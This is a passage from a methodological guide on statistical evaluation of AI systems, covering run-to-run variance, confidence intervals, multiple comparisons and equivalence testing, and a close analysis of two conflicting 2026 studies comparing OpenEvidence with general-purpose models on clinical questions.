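Agents take many steps, and an early difference can change the steps that follow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. They ran three open models in two agent programs at two temperatures, ten times each. The best and worst runs of each of the 12 combinations differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one case, two runs of the same model wrote identical text for 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file for the relevant code and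 put its repair in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this variation, and it lowered one model's average score in the simpler agent program from 31.4% to 20.4%. Hosted models are not fully repeatable even at temperature 0. Blackwell and colleagues recommend temperature 0 so that fewer repeats are needed, but Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise. The dosing example supports Miller's advice. If the questions had two options and temperature 0 made each system always give its more likely answer, both systems would get every easy question right and every hard one wrong. Both would score 50% on every run, which would hide the tool's real gain.

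Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured what share of the variation in an agent's results came from differences between questions, with the rest due to inconsistency between runs. They ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each GAIA question. On the hardest level, the share was 30% for GPT-4o and 63% for GPT-5. This share is useful for planning repeats, but they also propose trusting a gain in accuracy only if the share rises too. That rule would reject the real gain in the dosing example, where the share falls from 38% (0.09 / 0.24) for the baseline to 27% (0.0625 / 0.2275) for the better tool.

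### What more runs cannot fix

The tool in the example improves every hard question by the same amount, so extra runs are unusually effective. A real workflow may help on some questions and hurt on others. Suppose its search finds the right page for half of the hard questions, raising the success rate on those from 30% to 70%, and the wrong page for the other half, lowering the rate from 30% to 10%. The average gain is still 5 points.

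With one run, the standard error is again 4.0 points for both tools, so the evaluator can't tell the even tool from the uneven one. With five runs, it is 1.8 points for the even tool and 2.3 for the uneven one. With unlimited runs, it falls to 0.4 points for the even tool but only to 1.5 for the uneven one, because another set of questions might include more on which the uneven tool's search fails. The evaluator can estimate how common such questions are only by testing more questions.

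Hochlehnert and colleagues report results for LIMR, a version of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra training. Over ten runs on the 2024 AIME problems, LIMR averaged 30.7% and the original model 20.7%. Over ten runs on the 2025 problems, LIMR averaged 7.8% and the original 8.7%. Ten more runs on the 2024 problems would have made the evaluator more certain of the gain without showing that it did not carry over to the 2025 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as a sign that the extra training fitted the older problems too closely.

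Error bars that cover only the variation between repeated runs are too narrow for a claim about new questions. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Averaging ten runs reduces that noise to about 0.5 points. But the score also depends on which 500 repairs the benchmark contains, and including that variation raises the standard error to about 1.6 points.

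Pooling all the answers leads to a similar error. After five runs of 200 questions, an evaluator might calculate the standard error as if the 1,000 answers came from 1,000 independent questions. For the baseline, this gives 1.5 points instead of 2.4. With 100 runs, it would give 0.3 points instead of 2.1. Five answers to one question share its difficulty, so they contain less information about the question pool than answers to five different questions. Mustahsan and colleagues give the pooled formula for confidence intervals, although they warn against pooling elsewhere in their paper.

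The bootstrap, a common way to calculate an interval by simulation, avoids the mistake if it resamples whole questions:

1. Make a table with one row per question, containing all the runs of both systems.
2. Draw 200 rows at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some questions appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Calculate the tool's average lead on those rows.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the leads.

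Wang shows that this method agrees with the paired formula on a reasonably large benchmark. It is most useful for complicated scores that have no simple formula.

Some questions are also related. If the dosing benchmark has five questions on each of 40 drugs, a search that finds the wrong page may make all five answers wrong. In the extreme case, where the five are always right or wrong together, the benchmark effectively contains only 40 independent questions, and the true standard error is √5, or about 2.2, times the simple one. Miller found similar differences with Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it nearly doubled the standard error. Drawing whole groups in the second step, here all the questions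 about one drug, accounts for this. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that does so automatically.

Using the same LLM judge to grade every answer adds errors that more runs or questions won't remove. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) varied the judge and the wording of its instructions in studies of safety and political ideology. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that allowed for these choices, so the true uncertainty was two to three times as large. Adding questions made the usual confidence intervals less reliable, because the intervals narrowed around a figure that depended on one judge. A small trial with several judges and instructions shows whether this matters for a particular comparison.

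### Choosing the number of questions and runs

Miller turns the paired formula around to give the number of questions needed to detect a gain of a chosen size. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level:

n = 7.85 × (variance of the differences in success rate + sum of the two within-question variances / K) / gain²

The table applies this to a true gain of 5 points, entered as 0.05.

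| Runs per question | Questions, even tool | Answers per system | Questions, uneven tool | Answers per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 997 | 997 | 997 | 997 |
| 2 | 503 | 1,006 | 573 | 1,146 |
| 5 | 206 | 1,030 | 319 | 1,595 |
| 10 | 107 | 1,070 | 234 | 2,340 |

If new questions are free and each answer costs the same, it is always better to spend the budget on answers to new questions than on repeat runs. The advantage is slight for the even tool and large for the uneven one. Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a single score and advise evaluators to use every available question before adding runs. At least two runs are still useful, because you can't separate the two kinds of noise with only one.

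Good questions do cost money, however, especially if a pharmacist has to write and check them. The best number of runs is then about

K = √((cost of a question / cost of one run of both systems) × (sum of within-question variances / variance of the differences))

Suppose each question costs $20 to write and $4 to run once on both systems. For the uneven tool, the variance is 0.27 between runs and 0.0475 between questions, so K = √(5 × 5.7), or about five runs per question. A budget of $10,000 then covers 250 questions with five runs each, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points. With the same budget, the standard error would be 2.8 points for 416 questions with one run each and 2.5 points for 100 questions with 20 runs each.

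The variances have to come from earlier data or a trial on practice questions, and a trial with few runs makes the questions look more different than they are. With five runs, the per-question differences for the even tool would have a variance of about 0.0655, of which 0.063 is leftover run-to-run noise. The evaluator needs to subtract that noise to recover the true variance of 0.0025. Wang tested the calculation on a mathematics benchmark with five answers per problem, and the estimates were off by about 70% without this correction. The correction is only for planning. The standard error of the final result should include the leftover noise, because that noise affects the result.

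The evaluator should save the result for every question in every run, since a handful of total scores gives only a rough estimate of run-to-run variation. The evaluator should also set the number of runs in advance and keep to it, because adding runs until the gain becomes significant makes a false positive more likely.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation between runs, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Those runs would show which agent is better on the benchmark's 500 tasks. Judging whether it is also better on other software repairs requires accounting for the variation between tasks, which their calculation leaves out.

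### The average, the best run and the majority answer

Five runs can produce several headline scores. The table shows what each would be, on average, for the two systems in the example. The majority-answer scores are based on two options per question.

| What the evaluator reports | Baseline | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five runs | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| The best of the five complete runs | 63.2% | 68.3% |
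| The majority answer to each question | 57.7% | 65.4% |
| Questions with at least one right answer | 91.6% | 96.1% |
| Questions with five right answers | 29.6% | 30.0% |

The tool leads in every row, but comparing figures from different rows can give a very different result. The tool's best run scores 8 points above the baseline's average. If a question counts as solved when any of the tool's five runs got it right, the lead over the baseline's average is 36 points. Scored that way, the baseline would exceed its own average by 32 points. Both sides made the same number of attempts, so matching the budgets does not prevent this. A reader should check that the report describes the same calculation for both scores.

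The differences are just as large in real agents. The agent that averaged 34.4% in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests solved 52.9% of tasks in at least one of five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

For a user who takes the first answer, the average is the right figure. This also holds for the dosing tool, since its three internal attempts and vote count as one run. Other users may need another row of results. Wang imagines two models that are right 60% and 61% of the time on every true-or-false question. With enough runs, the second is significantly better on average, but a user who takes a majority vote over many answers would get nearly everything right with either. If answers can be tested for correctness, the ranking can reverse. A model with a 10% success rate on every question will solve them all given enough attempts, while a model that only ever solves the same half stays at 50%.

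### Very small benchmarks

The usual interval assumes average scores follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation with few questions. If a tool gets all 20 questions right, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it gets 19 right, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated benchmarks with known success rates to measure how often such intervals contain the true value. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the result that justifies using the bell curve.) With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and on smaller benchmarks they contained it less often. The bootstrap also performed poorly on smaller benchmarks, because it can only resample the few results available.

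For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software includes. It gives 84% to 100% for 20 right answers out of 20, and 76% to 99% for 19. A Bayesian interval that treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand gives similar results. Both intervals take almost no computation and perform as well as the usual ones on large benchmarks, so there is no need to decide how many questions are too few for the usual ones.

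Paired comparisons have the same problem. Suppose the tool and the baseline each answer the same 20 questions once. The tool alone is right on five, the baseline alone is right on none, and they do equally well on the other 15. The tool leads by 25 points, and a bootstrap gives an interval of about 10 to 45 points, which suggests a real difference. An exact test considers only the five questions on which they differ. If each system were equally likely to win each of those questions, one of them would win all five with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. For an interval, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing, and they supply code for it.

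Repeated runs help with small benchmarks too, but ten runs of 20 questions still sample only 20 questions. Some developers of agent benchmarks accept small numbers of tasks because the tasks are too hard to solve by guessing. Wang agrees that solving one famous open problem would prove a lot, but argues that once systems solve some tasks and fail others, a small benchmark has to meet the same statistical standard as any other.

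### Many comparisons at once

A test at the 5% level finds a significant difference one time in 20 when two systems are equally good. An evaluator who makes many comparisons should therefore expect some of these false alarms. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and compared all six pairs. At least one pair appeared significantly different in 19% of the simulations.

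Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. The scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly when tested one at a time, and three still did after correction for the number of tests. One of those three narrowly missed significance under a second reasonable method, which gave a p-value (the probability of so large a gap by chance alone) of 0.0034 against a cut-off of 0.0033.

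That cut-off comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, here 15. The Holm correction is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 15, the next with 0.05 / 14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cut-off. Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether the models differ at all, then comparing pairs with a correction.

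Large benchmarks need the correction too. Chandrahas re-examined the scores of nine models on MMLU, an older test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking would have been significant in an uncorrected test but were not after correction for all 36 pairs, including a gap of 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Chandrahas had only total scores, so had to treat the comparisons as unpaired. A paired test using the results for each question might have confirmed some of these gaps.

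How much an evaluator should correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. A comparison with one main baseline, named before the test, needs no correction. A claim that the tool beats all six baselines needs none either, because the tool has to pass every test. But if the claim is that the tool beats one of the six baselines, or does better on one drug class out of ten, the evaluator should correct for all the comparisons made, including those left out of the report.

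### Why a non-significant gap does not show equality

Suppose the one-run experiment on 200 questions finds a gain of 1 point. With a standard error of 4.0, the 95% interval runs from −7 to 9 points. The result is not significant, but it would be wrong to report that the workflow adds nothing, because a gain of 5 points fits the data well. Small, noisy experiments easily produce results like this, and someone who wants to show that a cheap model matches an expensive tool can take advantage of that.

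To show that two systems are practically equal, the evaluator first decides how large a difference would matter, for example 3 points. The systems count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval of the difference lies between −3 and 3. The level is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With five paired runs on 200 questions, the interval extends 3.0 points on either side of the observed difference, so even an observed difference of zero would barely pass. The evaluator would need about 570 questions, with five runs each, for an 80% chance of showing that two systems with the baseline's success rates are equivalent.

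*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies the same idea to changes in a model's behaviour after further training. The method sets the equivalence limits in advance and, where it finds no change, states how large a change it could have missed. It also compares two separate samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference beyond noise. Evaluators of specialised tools can do the same with two runs of the baseline. If the runs differ by 4 points with a standard error of 1.7, the test probably has a fault, such as a script that treats the two sides differently.

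A statistically significant gain isn't necessarily worthwhile. With enough questions and runs, even a half-point lead becomes significant, but a hospital may reasonably decide that it isn't worth the price. Reporting an interval, such as 0.3 to 0.7 points, as well as significance lets the hospital weigh the likely size of the gain against the price.

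## Compare against a closed commercial tool: two clinical studies that disagree

Most of the comparisons so far assume that the evaluator knows which model is inside the tool. But many commercial tools are closed, meaning their makers don't disclose the underlying model, prompts or settings. In June 2026, two studies compared OpenEvidence, a closed tool for doctors, with leading general-purpose models. The first found that the general-purpose models gave better answers, and the second found that OpenEvidence did.

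### What an evaluator can still compare

Five of the six baselines described earlier require the tool's own model or access to its parts. With a closed tool, the evaluator can run only the sixth, the strongest current general-purpose model. This compares two whole products, so it can show a buyer which one answers better but not how much the workflow contributed.

The first research team suggests that the scale and broad training of general-purpose models may matter more than medical tuning, though it concedes that the specialised tools' lower scores are hard to explain because their design is unknown. The second team concludes that engineering for a particular group of users can bring real gains. Neither study's design can support these explanations. OpenEvidence might instead have lost the first comparison because it was using an old model, and won the second because the company had since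 replaced that model.

A closed product can also change without notice, so the evaluator should collect all the answers within a few days, record the date and means of access, and repeat a sample of the questions at the end to check for changes.

### The study that favoured general-purpose models

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025) compared general-purpose models with two assistants for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Nature Medicine* published a much revised version on June 12, 2026, with newer general-purpose models and a new stage that used real clinical questions. The journal also released the *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' objections, the authors' replies and many details of the method.

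The first stage used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 97.4%, and that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also beat OpenEvidence (89.6%) and UpToDate (88.4%). Gemini's lead over OpenEvidence is 39 questions, too many to attribute to chance.

The second stage used 500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI published with grading criteria written by physicians. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers by majority vote, so the judges were the same three models the study was testing.

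For the third stage, the researchers took 100 queries that clinicians at the hospital system NYU Langone had sent to its internal GPT service during their work. Twelve US physicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. Three of them, assigned at random, rated each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The researchers also included Google's AI Overview, the automatic summary in Google Search, as an example of what any clinician can get for free.

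| System | HealthBench | Real queries, average rating | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | – | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 | 19% |

On the real queries, the three general-purpose models ranked above the other three systems, and every statistically significant difference was between these two groups. The systems did not differ significantly in how often the physicians flagged invented facts or harmful content.

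UpToDate's refusals may account for most of its deficit. If every refusal received the lowest rating of 1, UpToDate's average on the questions it answered would be (3.17 − 0.19 × 1) / 0.81, or about 3.68, as good as the general-purpose models. If refusals were rated higher on some dimensions, such as safety, this average would be lower. As with the cautious dosing tool in the scoring section, a hospital should judge UpToDate partly by what its clinicians do when the tool gives no answer.

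OpenEvidence rarely refused, and its lowest rating was for clarity, which averaged 2.84. If the overall figure is a simple average of the four dimensions, its other three ratings averaged about 3.37. The researchers concluded that OpenEvidence's weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The physicians' optional notes on low-rated answers fit this conclusion, since OpenEvidence received 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers. But it also received 12 of the 33 complaints about missing safety information, so presentation was not its only problem.

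The physicians often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.10 to 0.20, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Two physicians' ratings were within one point of each other 89% to 95% of the time, but on a four-point scale, random ratings would be that close 62.5% of the time. Agreement was better on whether an answer was acceptable (rated 3 or 4) or unacceptable (rated 1 or 2), at roughly 78% to 92%.

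Each physician rated an average of 150 answers, and over that many, these disagreements largely cancelled out. All 12 ranked the general-purpose models above the two clinical tools. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than any single rating, at least for these physicians and these 100 questions.

### What the peer reviewers objected to

One reviewer called the comparison unfair because the authors typed questions into the clinical tools' websites but queried the general-purpose models through an API, an interface for software. A website may add hidden instructions, shorten answers or change their layout. In the *Peer Review File*, the authors reply that the clinical tools had no public API, and that using the general-purpose models' websites would only have added more unknown influences. They changed the paper to acknowledge the problem.

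In the second round, the reviewer suggested matching the length and format of the answers. The authors declined because layout and length are part of what a clinician gets from a product. They added that a hospital can use a general-purpose model through its API instead of its website, but can't do this with the two clinical tools. Their argument is sound for a comparison of whole products. But because the answers weren't matched, OpenEvidence's low clarity rating may partly reflect its website, or how its answers looked after copying, and not just the text its model wrote.

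The same reviewer objected that the paper left out the prompts, the decoding settings and the procedure for sampling questions. The authors added the prompts to the supplementary material and reported that every run of the general-purpose models used a temperature of 0, a seed of 62 and web search. They could not supply the equivalent details for the clinical tools because the makers keep them secret.

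The authors also added the dates of access, which show another imbalance. They ran the newer general-purpose models in February 2026, but the clinical tools' answers for MedQA and HealthBench dated from September to November 2025. In those first two stages, they had therefore updated only the general-purpose side. The third stage, which used real queries, isn't affected, because they ran the clinical tools again and collected all the answers in February.

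Both reviewers raised concerns about contamination. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general-purpose models may have seen the questions in training. One reviewer added that a public benchmark may partly measure how new a model is, which favours companies that release models often. The authors responded by adding the 100 real queries, which had never been public. The general-purpose models also led on these, so contamination can't explain the whole result. It could still have inflated their leads on the two public benchmarks. With web search switched on, the models might also have found published questions and answers during the test.

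The authors also changed how HealthBench was graded. In the first version, the grader was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, although OpenAI had created the benchmark and another OpenAI model came first on it. The authors replaced GPT-4.1 with the panel of three models, and the reviewer accepted this as an improvement but still considered it circular. The authors then agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary. They also dropped their statistical comparison between clinical tools and general-purpose models as groups, because two tools and three models are too few to represent whole categories.

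### The study that favoured OpenEvidence

Feng and colleagues used questions that US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence between June 7 and 14, 2026. The pool contained 100 questions from each of 36 specialties. It excluded follow-up questions and tasks such as translation, documentation and summarising. Claude Opus 4.6 lightly reworded the questions to protect privacy. Physicians graded answers to 620 of them, in 1,156 side-by-side comparisons.

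The study compared the tool with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search. The table shows each system's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, among the physicians who saw answers without citations.

| Dimension | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
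| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

Each row adds up to about zero because one system's win is another's loss, so the margins don't show how often any system's answers were wrong. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the answers about equal in the remaining 40%. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that physicians called "much better", OpenEvidence's accuracy lead fell from 24.7 to 9.6 points but remained significant.

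Answer length and familiarity with the product don't fully explain the lead. Physicians tended to prefer longer answers, but OpenEvidence still led by 17.2 points on accuracy when its answer was the shorter one. Familiarity may have helped, since its lead was 33.8 points among physicians with an OpenEvidence account, but it was still 22.6 points among the rest.

The company's involvement is a more serious concern. OpenEvidence helped to plan the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the physicians and paid them. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company. They fixed the statistical analysis in advance, and the statistician did not know which system was which. These precautions protect the analysis but can't rule out bias in how the company selected the questions or recruited the physicians. The researchers have published the questions, answers and ratings, so outsiders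 can at least check whether the winning answers were better.

OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 214 responded (1.8%) and 149 completed the evaluation (1.2%). These 149 may differ from other US physicians in ways that nobody measured. They didn't know which system had written each answer, so such differences would favour OpenEvidence only if these physicians liked its kind of answer more than other physicians do or could recognise its style.

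The general-purpose models may also have done worse than they could have. Feng and colleagues gave them each question directly, with little added instruction, and acknowledge that prompts tailored to each model might improve the answers. They also used APIs, which normally lack the instructions a vendor builds into its chat product, so the models weren't quite what a clinician would find in a general user interface, although the paper describes the comparison that way. OpenEvidence, by contrast, came with everything the company had added for physicians.

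### Did temperature 0 and the seed take effect?

Both teams report a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed, 62 in the first study and 42 in the second. The temperature can't have taken effect on Claude Opus 4.8, which rejects that setting (see the section on decoding settings). Either the request didn't include it or some software removed it before the request reached the model. Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't have this restriction. The seed probably had no effect on either Claude model.

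The vendor documentation described earlier doesn't show which settings applied to the other models. OpenAI's rule that temperature works only with reasoning switched off comes from its guide to GPT-6, a later generation than GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. For those two models and Gemini, only the saved requests and responses could show this.

A missing seed or temperature would make the answers less repeatable but wouldn't obviously favour one side. The reasoning setting could matter more. Feng and colleagues write that each model determined its own thinking automatically, which could mean two things. They may have left the setting blank, in which case Claude Opus 4.8 answered without reasoning, its default, and its scores may be too low. Or they may have switched on a mode in which the model decides how much to reason, which would avoid this problem.

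### What could explain the reversal

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design. The table covers only the real clinical questions.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | 100 queries to a hospital's GPT service | 620 queries to OpenEvidence |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Website, February 2026 | API, June 2026 |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
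| Graders | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched to the question's specialty |
| Method | Each answer rated alone, from 1 to 4 | Two answers compared side by side |
| Dimensions found in only one study | Safety, clarity | Clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
| Higher-rated side | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence |

**Source of the questions.** Each study took its questions from people who were already using one of the two kinds of system, and that kind won. The source of the questions may have affected the result, because clinicians choose different tools for different jobs. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre, says he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a difficult case. If other clinicians do the same, the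 questions from OpenEvidence users would include more of the look-ups it handles well, and the hospital questions would include more of the cases that suit a general-purpose model.

Both teams used questions from HealthBench, which allows a partial test of this explanation. Vishwanath and colleagues found GPT-5.2 more than 25 points ahead of OpenEvidence. Feng and colleagues asked physicians to compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence again led, by 14.1 points in accuracy. The studies disagreed even on questions from the same collection, so the source of the questions can't be the only cause.

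The source of the questions may still be one cause of the disagreement. OpenEvidence's accuracy lead was 10.6 points smaller on HealthBench than on questions from its own users. The uncertainty range for that difference, calculated from the published intervals, is about −2 to 23 points, so the question source could have a large effect or none.

**Access and presentation.** Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's API to avoid faults from copying answers off the website, and they displayed all answers in the same format. If a confusing layout lowered OpenEvidence's ratings in the first study, these steps would have helped it in the second. Layout probably can't explain the whole reversal, because OpenEvidence's average of about 3.37 on the other three dimensions is below the general-purpose models' overall averages. The comparison is rough because OpenEvidence's average covers three dimensions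 and the other models' averages cover four. Testing the effect directly would require answers collected from the website and the API at the same time.

A prompt that asked for a concise, well-sourced answer for a physician might have improved the general-purpose models' results in the second study. An evaluator could test this by running the published questions with such a prompt, recording the reasoning setting, and asking new physicians to compare the answers with OpenEvidence's published ones.

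**Versions.** Two of the three general-purpose models in the second study were newer than those in the first, which should have improved their results. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first in a preview version, and it did better than OpenEvidence in the first study but worse in the second. Changes to the general-purpose models are therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, or since autumn 2025 for HealthBench. The company gave no version number for its API, so outsiders can't check what changed or run the old product again.

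**Graders.** Feng and colleagues suggest that specialists may judge questions in their own field differently, and note that the first study's 12 graders all came from one institution and weren't known to be matched to the topics. For example, a cardiologist may notice an outdated recommendation that a general physician would miss. The available data can't show whether this happened, because no answer was graded by both a specialist in its topic and a non-specialist. The second study had more graders, which makes its result more precise but doesn't remove the possible bias from its low response rate.

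The two studies measured partly different things. The first included clarity, which suits fluent general-purpose models, while the second included source quality and verifiability, which suit a product built around medical literature. This difference can't explain the disagreement on accuracy, but that disagreement may be smaller than the headline results suggest. In one reply to reviewers, Vishwanath and colleagues describe OpenEvidence's correctness as comparable to that of the other systems, but in another they report the same two groups of systems on every dimension. A small deficit in correctness would fit both statements.

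Whether graders see answers alone or in pairs can also change how much style affects their ratings, as the scoring section showed. An evaluator could test whether the grading method explains the disagreement by asking new physicians to rate the second study's published answers on the first study's four-point scale. If the general-purpose models came out ahead, the grading method would be a likely cause of the reversal. If OpenEvidence still led, the question source, the prompts and the product's later improvements would be more likely explanations.

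### The public dispute

OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the *Nature Medicine* paper and apologise. Spichak reports that the company alleged serious flaws in the method and an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company said the researchers had asked for access to its API to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, a co-author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests under the rules of the institution and the journal.

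Even if the company's account is correct, it doesn't show that the results are wrong. The account also partly supports the authors' defence of their method, because a refusal to provide an API would explain why they had to use the website. Both studies involve an organisation with a possible interest in the outcome, so the parts that outsiders can check deserve more weight. The second study is easier to check because its questions, answers and ratings are public.

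OpenEvidence's main objection to the method, which it posted on LinkedIn, was that contamination made the benchmarks unreliable (Kucharski, *Benchmark bickering*). The peer reviewers had also raised this objection. It is reasonable for MedQA and HealthBench, but it doesn't apply to the 100 unpublished queries. The company later announced, in September 2026, that its new Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). If contamination makes MedQA a poor test of general-purpose models, a perfect score on it is also weak evidence for OpenEvidence.

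UpToDate said that the sample was small, that others couldn't reproduce it, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for judging the answers. The criticism of the sample is fair, because the researchers published their grading criteria and some sample questions but not the full set of 100. Keeping test questions private protects them from contamination but prevents others from checking whether they favour one side. The researchers could let an independent group hold the questions and run new systems on them.

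Brett Beaulieu-Jones and Shamim Nemati also questioned the study in a letter to *Nature Medicine*, "Limited benchmarks constrain the conclusions of a general-purpose versus clinical AI comparison". *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the letter as objecting that the benchmarks were too narrow to support the conclusion. Two outside experts, Rodman and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, told Spichak that the physicians' ratings of answers to real queries were the most compelling part of the study, though Ghassemi expected such ratings to favour the more fluent general-purpose models.

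### A later test with mixed results

Zhao and colleagues tested OpenEvidence, the Chinese medical model Baichuan-M4 and eight general-purpose models on 1,536 questions in Chinese. Each system's score was the share of available points it earned, and an answer with a safety-critical error earned no points. The table shows the scores on the two sets of open-ended questions. In the first set, a short case description contained a clear question and all the necessary facts. In the second, the system received a full laboratory report and had to identify the clinical problem itself.

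| System | Short cases | Laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 0.658 (1st) | 0.374 (2nd) |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.442 (4th) | 0.345 (3rd) |
| OpenEvidence | 0.363 (7th) | 0.447 (1st) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.448 (3rd) | 0.213 (9th) |

OpenEvidence ranked first of ten on one set and seventh on the other, although the same team graded both with the same automatic grader. If the ranking can change this much between two sets of questions from one benchmark, it might also change between questions from two different services. But the pattern doesn't match Rodman's division of labour, because OpenEvidence did better on the laboratory reports, where the problem was not stated, than on the short cases with a clear question.

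The results don't settle the dispute. The researchers didn't test Gemini or Claude, and they again reached OpenEvidence through its website while using APIs for most of the other systems. They asked each system each question only once. The scoring often required the name of a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, which may have put an American product such as OpenEvidence at a disadvantage.

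### A design that would settle the dispute

A new study should give every system questions from three sources: OpenEvidence's users, a hospital's general-purpose chatbot, and a service connected to neither, such as a hospital library that answers clinicians' questions. If the question source explains the reversal, OpenEvidence will lead on the first set and trail on the second. The third set would show whether OpenEvidence or the general-purpose models do better on questions that neither product's users chose.

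Each set needs several hundred questions. In the second study, OpenEvidence won about 41% of its accuracy comparisons and lost about 17%. These figures give each comparison a variance of about 0.52. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 15 points in OpenEvidence's lead between two sources, the evaluator needs

n = 7.85 × (0.52 + 0.52) / 0.15² ≈ 360

questions from each source, with one comparison involving OpenEvidence for each question. The 100 hospital queries in the first study would be far too few. Three sets of 360 questions require 1,080 comparisons, slightly fewer than the 1,156 that the second study collected on questions from OpenEvidence's users.

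The evaluator should collect all the answers in the same week. The general-purpose models should have web search, and the evaluator should record their reasoning setting. Each model should answer every question twice, once with the bare question and once with a matched prompt that describes the reader and the kind of answer needed. For a random sample of the questions, the evaluator should also collect answers from each product's own website. Comparing these with the API answers would show how much the means of access affects the results.

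Physicians should grade answers to questions in their own specialty. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, should rate single answers from 1 to 4, and the other half should compare answers in pairs. Both groups should use the same list of dimensions. Some questions should also go to physicians from other specialties, to measure how matching physicians to their specialty affects the grades. The evaluator should decide in advance how to score refusals, and record which AI products each physician already uses, including OpenEvidence and general-purpose chatbots.

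An organisation with no stake in either side should choose the questions, recruit and pay the physicians, and hold the data. OpenEvidence and the first study's researchers could comment on the plan beforehand, which would make it harder for the losing side to reject the result later. After the test, the organisation should publish all the questions, answers and ratings.

This design would show which product answers which questions better. The organisation could find out whether OpenEvidence's workflow accounts for any advantage only if the company also named its underlying model, or let the organisation run that model without the workflow on the same questions.
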